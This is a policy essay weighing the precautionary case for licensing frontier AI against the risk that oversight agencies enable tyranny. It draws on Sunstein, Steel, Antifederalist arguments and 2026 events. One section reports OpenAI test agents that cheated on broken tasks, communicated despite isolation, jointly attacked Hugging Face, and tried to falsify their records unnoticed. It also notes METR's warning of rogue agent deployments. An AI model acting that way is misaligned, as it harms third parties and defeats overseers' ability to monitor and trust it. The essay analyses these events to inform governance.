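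Sunstein also wants governments to avoid gratuitous costs and illicit grounds. Harvard Law School's *The Price Is Right*, an article about one of his later books, gives the examples of a regulation that costs over a billion dollars to save a few lives and surveillance of people because of their political views. The example law could avoid gratuitous costs by exempting training runs that nobody considers dangerous, and it could forbid the agency to refuse a license because of an applicant's politics. People who fear AI and people who fear the state could both support these changes. However, a ban on illicit grounds depends on courts to enforce it, and a government trying to make itself permanent would probably try to weaken the courts early.

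The last idea is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Sunstein warns that it runs into particular problems when people have no common measure for the goods at stake. They lack such a measure for comparing extinction with tyranny. According to the Harvard Law School article, his later book also advises against letting worst cases drive policy, which is hard to reconcile with much reliance on maximin.

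In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein proposed replacing the precautionary principle with close attention to costs and benefits and a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks. Mandel and Gathii (2006), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis versus the Precautionary Principle*, agreed that his critique of the precautionary principle had merit, but found that his proposals did not solve the problems of cost-benefit analysis or of bringing social values into decisions. They preferred to revise the principle to withstand his criticism. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule makes a parallel argument about constitutional design in *Precautionary Constitutionalism*.

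Another practical question is who would weigh the risks. Stern and Wiener, in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, point out that the United States had a procedure for reviewing precautions against health and environmental risks and rejecting bad ones, but nothing similar for counterterrorism. They urged the government to create one. If a legislature treated the AI agency as part of national security, the agency's decisions could escape this kind of review too.

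### Does anyone hold the strong principle?

One reply to Sunstein is that he attacks a principle hardly anyone believes. He agrees that the weak principle is sensible and calls it a truism. He thinks it is mainly useful against people who demand proof of harm before they will accept any burden to prevent it. He suggests applying it by matching the response to the strength of the evidence, with research for weak evidence, public disclosure for stronger evidence, and controls for still stronger evidence.

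The strong principle has supporters. Sunstein quotes the president of Friends of the Earth, who told a US Senate subcommittee in 2002 that some risky activities should not go ahead until scientific evidence "shows that the damage will not occur". A European conference on the seas declared that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety should stop an activity. Some scholars also defend demanding versions of the principle. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* counts the philosophers Stephen Gardiner and Daniel Steel among those whose principles can conflict with standard cost-benefit analysis. Their principles include conditions that are missing from the version Sunstein criticizes, so his argument does not automatically refute them.

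Switching to the weak principle avoids the paradox, even when both dangers are catastrophic. But it gives a legislator little guidance, because both sides can invoke it equally well.

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) distinguishes three kinds of precautionary principle: rules for selecting a policy, requirements about how people should choose one, and principles about what to believe. Sunstein's argument applies only to the first kind, so another way to avoid it is to interpret the principle as one of the other two. If the principle merely required a legislature to study both catastrophes before voting, for example, it would forbid neither result.

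A principle about belief might require officials to give more weight to evidence of harm than to evidence of safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to Hans Jonas, a German philosopher who recommended trusting pessimistic forecasts over optimistic ones. Someone who applied Jonas's advice only to AI would probably support the example law, but applying it to the state as well would make them more worried about both, with no clear reason to change which they considered worse. Critics also object that discounting good news distorts people's beliefs and eventually does more harm than good.

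Some people defend the strong principle as a corrective, because officials neglect distant dangers and the people least able to protect themselves. Sunstein accepts that it sometimes does good in this way, but argues that the neglected people may be on both sides. His example is the European limit on aflatoxin, a carcinogen, in imported food. The limit was forecast to prevent one death a year in the EU, where 33,000 people a year died of liver cancer. World Bank economists expected it to cut African exports of cereals, dried fruits and nuts to the EU by 64 percent. The same problem arises with the example law, since future generations have a stake on both sides.

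### How plausible a threat has to be

A higher threshold of plausibility would remove many of the rival risks that Sunstein relies on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle, which calls for reasonable measures against threats that are "plausible and serious". To be plausible, a threat must have scientific arguments for taking it seriously, which can draw on evidence such as precedent, analogy, or how well the threat fits with other knowledge. A threat can be plausible even if people think it will almost certainly never happen.

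This reply works well when only one side has a credible catastrophe. Without a threshold, an opponent of any precaution can invent a disaster that the precaution might cause. Pascal's wager has a similar problem. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, but one can also imagine a god who punishes believers. Resnik's test would exclude a story in which fitting smoke filters to a factory leads to world war, so the factory would still have to fit them.

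The test does not exclude either danger for the example law. AI companies could not rule out that their models would help novices with biological weapons, and an agency that decides who may train a model could plainly favor the government's friends. A stricter test might exclude one of them, but which one would depend on the kind of evidence it demanded, so whoever chose the test could largely choose the result. Tyranny would pass more easily if the test emphasized precedent, because governments have often abused their powers, while the danger from AI would pass more easily if it emphasized experiments, because researchers can test today's models in a laboratory but not a future dictatorship.

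One could also raise the threshold of harm and apply the principle only to catastrophes. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* describes the principle, very roughly, as advice to put avoiding catastrophe first, even if that means giving up substantial benefits. On that reading, neither the expense of a stricter arsenic limit nor most of the other side effects in Sunstein's cases would count against regulation. But the advice assumes a catastrophe on one side and benefits on the other, while the example law has a possible catastrophe on both sides.

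### Steel's consistency requirement

Daniel Steel gives the most developed answer in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He thought that earlier defenders of the principle had not adequately answered some fundamental challenges. A review with the same title as the book explains that Steel builds each version of the principle from a harm condition (how bad the outcome would be), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence must be) and a recommended precaution. One version would phase out or significantly restrict any activity that could lead to a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism.

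Steel then requires the three parts to fit together, which he calls proportionality. This includes *consistency*, which means that a version of the principle may not recommend both for and against the same precaution, and *efficiency*, which means preferring less costly precautions. Steel's answer to Sunstein rests on consistency. If a version recommends against its own precaution, Steel concludes that this version is unsuitable for the case, not that precaution is incoherent in general.

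A version of the precautionary principle that applies only to catastrophes with a plausible mechanism can avoid Sunstein's paradox. For example, it can recommend a modest carbon tax as a precaution against climate change. The tax would have costs, but it is hard to describe a plausible way for it to end civilization, so the principle doesn't also forbid it.

This problem does arise with the example law. If the version of the principle covers any plausible path to catastrophe, it requires the legislature to restrict large training runs. But the licensing agency is also a plausible path to catastrophe, so the same version forbids creating it. The version also forbids the precaution that opponents of the law favor, which is to leave training unlicensed. Neither side can use this version and satisfy Steel's requirement.

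They could change the harm condition to count only extinction. Tyranny would then no longer be an objection, and the law could pass the test. But the objection would return if the condition also counted the permanent loss of political freedom. The choice between these conditions depends on how bad people think tyranny would be, which they cannot work out from consistency.

Changing the precaution is more promising. Compulsory disclosure gives officials much less power than licensing, so it is harder to explain how it could produce a lasting tyranny. A version that recommended only disclosure might satisfy consistency even for someone who takes both catastrophes seriously. Steel's requirement can thus help a legislature choose among oversight powers by ruling out those that could plausibly lead to disaster themselves. The remaining powers may still be too weak, since a developer could report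 a dangerous training run and then go ahead with it.

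## The precautionary case against unregulated frontier AI

People who want the stronger powers of the example law, and not just compulsory disclosure, usually argue from precaution. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A catastrophe caused by frontier AI is a credible possibility.
2. Conclusive evidence of the danger may come too late to prevent it.
3. Developers profit from taking risks that fall mostly on other people, so they take more risk than the public would accept.
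4. Governments should therefore regulate frontier AI without waiting for proof.

The conclusion applies the weak precautionary principle to AI. The second premise adds a reason to hurry, and the third adds a reason not to leave safety to the companies. The argument doesn't establish how strong the regulation should be, so a legislator could accept all of it and vote only for compulsory testing.

### Whether a catastrophe is credible

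The first premise does not require a catastrophe to be likely. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that many informed people take the danger seriously, although building AI gives them no special knowledge of how civilizations collapse. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives a more direct reason for concern in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he argues that nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human AI system behave as its developers intend. Given the stakes, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about.

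One objection is that evidence of serious harm is not evidence of extinction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) take the danger seriously but insist that each step towards extinction needs its own argument. In a typical sequence, an AI system does harm in the real world, the harm spreads widely, attempts to stop it fail, civilization breaks down, and the survivors cannot recover. People live in many places and circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster might leave some alive.

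Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities, but made-up ones show how much the chance of the final outcome depends on the later steps. Suppose an AI system has already done serious harm and four more steps remain. If each has a 1 in 2 chance of following from the one before, the chance of the final outcome is 1 in 16. If each has a 1 in 10 chance, it is 1 in 10,000. Someone could call both of these chances credible.

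Supporters of regulation can reply that they need to show only a plausible threat, and that not every catastrophe requires the whole sequence. An engineered disease could kill millions without ending civilization. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a slower route that could begin without a disaster, in which people hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they have no realistic way to take them back.

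The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to putting numbers on the danger. They write in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*: "The whole idea of estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have no past data against which to calibrate such predictions. They conclude that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates, and they reject the precautionary principle.

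Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody forecasting human extinction has a track record, and this is a serious problem for break-even analysis. But a risk that nobody can estimate could still be large. A government that does nothing because the estimates are speculative is acting as if the risk were low, and it has no better evidence for that. Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle is meant for dangers to which nobody can assign a probability.

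The objection also applies to estimates of lasting tyranny, so it is a reason to be wary of drastic commitments on either side. It is a much weaker reason to reject measures that impose little burden, such as a duty to report accidents.

### Whether the evidence will come in time

The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues discuss, would postpone regulation aimed at existential threats from AI until regulators know more. Waiting is sensible if regulators will learn more and still have time to act. Another reason to wait is that rules written today may target the wrong danger.

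Bengio replies that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, while laws, regulatory bodies and treaties take years or decades to set up. Before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, Bengio included, thought its abilities were decades away. Druzin and colleagues compare the situation to the climate negotiations of 1991, when Vanuatu's ambassador said that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The comparison is imperfect because sea level rises slowly and scientists can measure it, while AI is difficult to measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who work with the independent AI testing organization METR, find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

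Casper and colleagues add that a government that waits for evidence may not get it, because companies decide what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong, although other researchers could have learned from one. Research is also biased towards harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings.

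Much of the evidence comes from the companies that regulation would affect. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues criticize an article by 17 researchers that called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI policy. The article did not disclose that five of the 17 had ties to AI companies.

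Some advocates of precaution see certain demands for more evidence of AI risk as a familiar tactic for delaying regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic steps. In 2024 members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risk, because they said there was little scientific evidence of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence.

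The comparison with tobacco is effective but selective, because people remember tobacco precisely because the danger was real. Estimating how often it is a mistake to demand evidence would also require counting the warnings that turned out to be wrong. A company's argument for waiting also isn't wrong just because the company benefits from delay.

The paper's remedy is its stronger part. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with their AI systems from rules about how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is the first kind of rule and requiring nutrition labels is the second. They argue that ignorance about AI is a reason to pass rules of the second kind, because these can produce the evidence people are asking for. This argument supports compulsory disclosure and testing much more strongly than it supports a power to stop a training run.

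### Who gains and who bears the risk

Bengio regards catastrophic AI risk as an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. He compares it to the damage from fossil fuels and from thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects.

Developers have their own incentives to make AI safe. Extinction would kill them too, they have reputations to protect, and customers prefer products that work safely. But these incentives may be far too small. Suppose that skipping some safety work would earn a company $10 billion and add a 1 in 100,000 chance of human extinction. At $7 million per life, the US government figure that Wiener used, the expected loss to 8 billion people is $560 billion. If the company's owners and staff number 100,000, their own share of that loss is $7 million. The company would therefore profit from taking the risk, even though the expected loss to humanity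 far exceeds the company's gain.

The numbers are invented, and most people at AI companies presumably do care about strangers. But even a conscientious company may fear that if it slows down, a less careful rival will overtake it. Druzin and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each competitor does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Courts could not correct the incentive by awarding damages after an extinction. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even when it was not at fault, might help with smaller disasters.

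The third premise is sound as a criticism of companies, but it gives less support to the idea that governments will do better. Druzin and colleagues point out that countries are also competing for the military and commercial advantages of AI, so a government that licenses its national champion may have much the same incentives as the company.

### The evidence of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

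Many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had been given tasks that an error in the test made impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. Some risked their own results to help the others, and some looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

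This is good evidence that large numbers of AI systems can pursue goals their developers did not intend, without the developers noticing. During the debate on SB 1047, the industry group Chamber of Progress described "machines run amok" as an imagined threat with no basis in reality, a claim that is now hard to defend.

The attack is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain lasting power. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong quote the full report's heading that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans", and OpenAI's statement that it deactivated the main model involved. Of the steps that Sienicki and Sienicki list, the incident includes real-world harm, but people could still intervene.

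The inquiry was narrow. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at one week, and relied on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They warn that the agents were often unreliable.

Experts disagree about how much the attack matters. One of the investigators, in the personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The security company Recorded Future takes a less alarmed view in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. Even on that view, the incident supports the third premise, since OpenAI ran the test and Hugging Face suffered the attack. But if poor controls at one company were the main cause, a legislature might be able to deal with the problem through ordinary security rules, without licensing training.

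The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Starting such a deployment is much easier, however, than keeping it going once people try to shut it down.

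The other important finding of 2026 is that AI may be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarized in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), was based on an 11-week study of internal data and interviews with about 15 employees at Anthropic, one of the leading developers. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

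This strengthens the second premise most, because faster progress leaves governments less time to respond. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. However, METR's evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

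Faster research could also bring new medicines sooner, so speed does not by itself imply danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but the redaction leaves legislators dependent on what a company agrees to release, much as Casper and colleagues warned.

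### Whether international law already requires regulation

Druzin and colleagues go beyond the precautionary argument by claiming that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law that now extends beyond the environment. They then connect it to the right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them. Human rights law has a practical advantage because it already has courts and monitoring bodies that can hear complaints.

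Several rulings support the precautionary case. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions when there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights relied partly on the precautionary principle when it found that Romania had failed to assess certain industrial risks seriously or to inform the public about them.

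Druzin and colleagues fairly report other authorities that count against their argument. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a principle of general or customary law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach does not necessarily reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues accept that reversing the burden lacks sufficient international support, but consider it logical for AI because the developers hold most of the information.

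The favorable rulings concern familiar hazards such as mining and industrial pollution, and they mostly require states to investigate, inform people and take reasonable care. A court would have to extend them a long way to find that a country was breaking the law by not having a licensing agency. It is easier to show that precaution permits regulation than that it requires regulation. The WTO's Appellate Body has ruled that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. That could help a country defend the example law if a trading partner challenged it as a trade barrier.

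Druzin and colleagues start with the right to life because people need to be alive to enjoy any other right. This makes sense when extinction is the only catastrophe under discussion. But a government could use a duty to protect life to justify powers that it later turned against free expression and privacy, which human rights law also protects. Tyrannies also kill people, so even the right to life does not clearly favor the stronger law.

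### The cost of precaution

Opponents of the precautionary argument usually object that precaution would sacrifice too much. McGinnis argues that the benefits of AI are certain and its existential risks are not, while Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin warn of lost growth and competitiveness. Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration requires only cost-effective measures, which means finding an inexpensive way to reduce a danger, not showing that the reduction is worth the expense. Bengio accepts that both the benefits and the risks matter, but thinks it may be worthwhile to "find the cure for cancer a bit later" if the alternative is a risk that everyone dies.

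Delaying AI by a few years would slow economic growth and postpone new medicines, and some patients would die waiting for them. These losses are still small compared with extinction. If they were the only harms, the case for acting before the danger is proven would be strong.

The argument treats the cost of precaution as tolerable because it counts only costs of this kind. Bengio does worry that governments could use advanced AI to oppress their own people, and concludes that the world needs political institutions to prevent it. People who fear the state would ask what happens if one of those institutions becomes the means of oppression. If the example law made lasting tyranny more likely, its cost could also be a catastrophe, and none of the three premises helps a legislator decide whether to accept that risk.

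## The precautionary case against strong oversight powers

People feared protective powers long before AI existed. During the debate over the US Constitution in 1787 and 1788, some Antifederalists, who opposed it, warned that an army raised for defense could become a tool of despotism. Vermeule studied such arguments in *Precautionary Principles in Constitutional Law* (2012). They work much like the precautionary principle in environmental law, except that the risk is abuse of power rather than pollution.

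Someone who makes this argument against the example law can accept that frontier AI is dangerous and that the agency's first officials would be honest. They worry that later officials would inherit the same powers, along with AI systems that could make those powers much harder to resist.

### Brutus, Hume and the worst case

Robert Yates, an Antifederalist who wrote as "Brutus", offered the most sweeping rule, an axiom that the people should never authorize their rulers to do anything that would injure the people if done. Vermeule points out that this ignores how likely the injury is. The axiom is in effect a strong precautionary principle in which the dangerous activity is granting power.

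Brutus's axiom rules out the example law, since the agency could stop a training run for a corrupt reason. But it also rules out taxes, prisons and armies, because a government can turn any of them against its people. Chief Justice John Marshall mocked the Antifederalists for treating the mere possibility of abuse as a conclusive argument. Yet he reasoned in much the same way in 1819, when he ruled that states could not tax federal institutions because "the power to tax involves the power to destroy".

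The philosopher David Hume's version is easier to defend. Hume advised anyone designing a government to suppose that every man is a knave who cares only for his private interest. Vermeule reads this as advice about design, not as a claim that all officials are knaves, and gives two reasons for following it. The first is that a bad official may do far more harm than a good one does good. The second is that the designers may have no idea how many officials will be bad. They might then apply maximin and choose the rules that limit the damage if every official is bad.

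Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good head of the AI agency does 1 unit of good and a bad one does 20 units of harm. The office then does more harm than good on average if more than 1 in 21 heads is bad. The chance of getting at least one bad head also grows over time. If each new head has a 5 percent chance of being bad, the chance that at least one of the first ten is bad is about 40 percent. A country can usually recover from an ordinary abuse once the bad head leaves, but one bad head might be enough to create a lasting tyranny.

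The result depends on the assumption that a good head of the agency does only modest good. If a good head might prevent human extinction, the same arithmetic could favor creating the office.

Worst-case thinking influenced the American Constitution, which lets Congress fund an army for no more than two years at a time. Melancton Smith of New York wanted more checks than the country then needed, because he expected Congress to become corrupt eventually. But people who feared the same danger disagreed about how to prevent it. Edmund Randolph called a single president the "foetus of monarchy", while James Wilson thought one would be the best safeguard against tyranny. An AI agency would raise the same question, because a single director is easier for voters and courts to hold responsible but also easier for a president to control.

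### Vague terms and cheap surveillance

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), applies the older fear to AI regulation. Patel expects AI systems to make up 99 percent of the workforce in the army, government and private business within 20 years. Rulers would then have soldiers and officials who never refuse an order. Patel contrasts them with the East German border guards of 1989, who would not shoot at people crossing to the West.

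Patel objects to an AI regulator mainly because its key terms, such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security", could mean whatever a government wanted. Officials could call a model manipulative for telling users that the president's tariffs were a mistake, or a security threat for refusing to help with mass surveillance. They could even ban models with a sense of right and wrong by arguing that a model able to refuse orders is an "autonomy risk".

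Better drafting could solve part of this problem. The example law's size threshold is easy enough to apply, but defining when the agency may refuse a license is much harder. If scientists could say exactly what makes a model catastrophic, the law could list those features and a judge could check for them. Scientists can't yet do this. That uncertainty is the precautionary reason for letting officials act early, but it also makes it hard for a court to tell an honest refusal from a corrupt one.

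Patel cites the Patriot Act of 2001 as a precedent. The Act let investigators collect records "relevant" to an investigation, and the National Security Agency used that word to justify collecting the records of nearly every phone call in America, on the theory that some might be useful. The program ran for years with the approval of a secret court.

AI would also remove a practical limit on surveillance, the lack of staff to watch every camera. Patel estimates that having a model watch the roughly 100 million security cameras in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year. The estimate assumes the model processes one frame every ten seconds, or about 3.15 million frames per camera each year. At 1,000 tokens (the units in which a model processes data) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens, each camera would cost about $315 a year. Patel expects the price of a given level of ability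 to fall tenfold every year, which would bring the total to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two.

This estimate covers only the cost of analyzing the images. A government would also have to obtain the footage and act on what it found. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would fall to the estimated level in a year at Patel's rate of decline.

The estimate is a good reason to fear governments that have AI, but a weaker reason to oppose licensing. Patel expects freely downloadable models to be good enough for this kind of surveillance by 2028, so a government could carry it out without any power over AI companies. The example law is more relevant to another of Patel's concerns, that people will get much of their news and political advice through AI. An agency that decides which models may exist could influence that news and advice.

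### Why chips are harder to control than uranium

Some proposals go well beyond the example law and would control most of the world's supply of AI chips. The blogger thedavidsj objects in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that advocates of such controls weigh extinction only against a delay in AI's benefits. Whoever ran the controls would have great power, because the controls must be severe and the chips matter so much. The author thinks this power could lead to permanent authoritarian rule, especially while democracy is weakening in many places, and that the result might be worse than no future at all.

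AI chips are harder to oversee without intrusive surveillance than uranium, which advocates often cite as something governments already control without oppressing anyone. Uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the fuel and the power plants without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so inspectors who want to know whether someone is using them dangerously have to look at what that person is computing. One author, who reports having had a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical way around this and concluded that there probably isn't one. Privacy-preserving checks on chips would weaken this objection to oversight if they worked.

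The argument about uranium is persuasive when applied to controls on all AI chips. It applies less to the example law, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs and the agency could inspect those companies without monitoring everyone else. But the agency would still have to find unlicensed runs. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with fewer chips, it would have to lower its threshold and watch many more people.

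The author supports some export controls and some know-your-customer rules for chip sellers. The essay's boldest claim is that severe controls would probably create more risk than they removed. The author presents this as a personal judgment and doesn't estimate either risk.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for killing people without a human making the decision. The Trump administration demanded that Anthropic drop the restrictions, and the company refused. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which keeps military contractors from using Claude in their defense work. According to Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for more oversight of AI, governments had previously used the label only against foreign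 adversaries.

The government's practical concern was reasonable. A military that relies on a private company's software doesn't want the company to decide mid-operation that its terms forbid the mission. Patel agrees, and would probably have refused to sign such a contract. Wiblin reports a democratic argument from Palmer Luckey, the founder of the military contractor Anduril. Even a term such as "do not target innocent civilians" requires somebody to decide who is a civilian, and Luckey thinks elected leaders should make that decision, not corporate executives.

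Critics mostly accept that the Pentagon could have ended Anthropic's contract and bought from someone else, but they object that it tried to ruin the company. Wiblin notes that Anthropic could not suddenly cut the military off under its existing contract, and that the government soon accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI that it had called intolerable from Anthropic. He also cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to say that the military should use it however it wants.

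Hegseth had made two designations under two statutes, and Anthropic (2026) challenged them in separate courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one of them. She called it "Orwellian" to brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government (MacKenzie, *Court Blocks Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Designation*). When she struck the designation down in August, she noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after issuing it (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), and wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics.

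On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the danger that overly restricted models might shut down during a military operation. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorized work.

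Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

### The June order and the withdrawn models

In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" for the government to examine frontier models before release. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a discussion on LessWrong, compares the order with a leaked draft and finds that the review period fell from 90 days to 30. The order states that it does not create compulsory licensing. The legal site Just Security argues that to require licenses lawfully, the president would have had to point to an existing statute, which the order doesn't do,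 or get a new one from Congress.

The government nevertheless kept models off the market. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to the legal site Lawfare's October 2026 article "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System". The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, calls the action a chaotic ban on foreigners using one of the models, Claude Fable 5. OpenAI then limited its new GPT-5.6 models to organizations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted under government pressure and said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

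Officials had a security reason for these steps. The order was about cybersecurity, and the Brennan Center accepts that the administration could not ignore the serious national security risks of advanced models. The attack on Hugging Face the next month made that concern look more reasonable.

Critics with quite different politics objected to the method. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) agrees that it is voluntary in name only, and says that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but would not publish it. One critic in the LessWrong discussion says that most employees of the AI companies can't learn how the system works because the details are classified. Secrecy is a serious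 problem for anyone worried about abuse, because companies and voters who have never seen the rules can't show that officials broke them.

### Powers borrowed from other laws

In both disputes the government used powers that Congress had created for something else. Patel says the supply-chain law was meant to keep parts made by the Chinese company Huawei out of American military equipment. The Pentagon also threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to keep factories running during the Korean War. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier 2026) argues that the appeals court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words showed that Congress had other threats in mind.

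Patel concludes that a government willing to stretch unrelated laws should not receive one designed for AI. But the same facts also show that rejecting the example law wouldn't protect AI companies from political pressure, since US officials held back models and punished a developer without a licensing statute. Patel lists other ways to apply pressure, including permits for the power plants that data centers need, antitrust cases, and contracts with the companies that supply chips and money. If the government can already do much of the same damage, the law adds less risk of tyranny.

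A licensing law could still add considerably to the government's power. Export controls and contracting rules affect finished models and particular customers, whereas refusing a license could stop a model from being built. Abuse would also be harder to challenge. Anthropic could argue that Congress never meant the supply-chain statute for a case like its own, but a company refused a license could not make that argument about a licensing law.

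However, a statute could require published criteria and written reasons for each refusal, which the current arrangements lack. It would have to bar officials from using the older powers instead, or they could choose whichever law was more convenient. The events of 2026 are therefore a stronger argument against vague and secret powers than against licensing itself.

They are also weak evidence about lasting tyranny, because Anthropic criticized the government openly, won one of its two cases and kept preparing to sell shares to the public.

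### Were advocates of regulation naive?

Patel calls people who campaign for AI safety regulation, particularly Anthropic, naive because the government could apply more of the same pressure with the powers they want it to have. The investor Marc Andreessen made the related complaint that everyone who had favored government control of AI now opposed it.

Andreessen is really accusing the advocates of hypocrisy, and Wiblin answers him by comparing the government to a fire chief. A person can support a law that lets the chief close streets for safety and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes to let people through. Likewise, it matters how and why a government controls AI, not just whether it does.

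This answers the charge of hypocrisy well, but it does not answer Patel's objection. Citizens who give a fire chief that power are not hypocrites if the chief abuses it, but they may have been careless if they had good reason to expect the chief to be corrupt.

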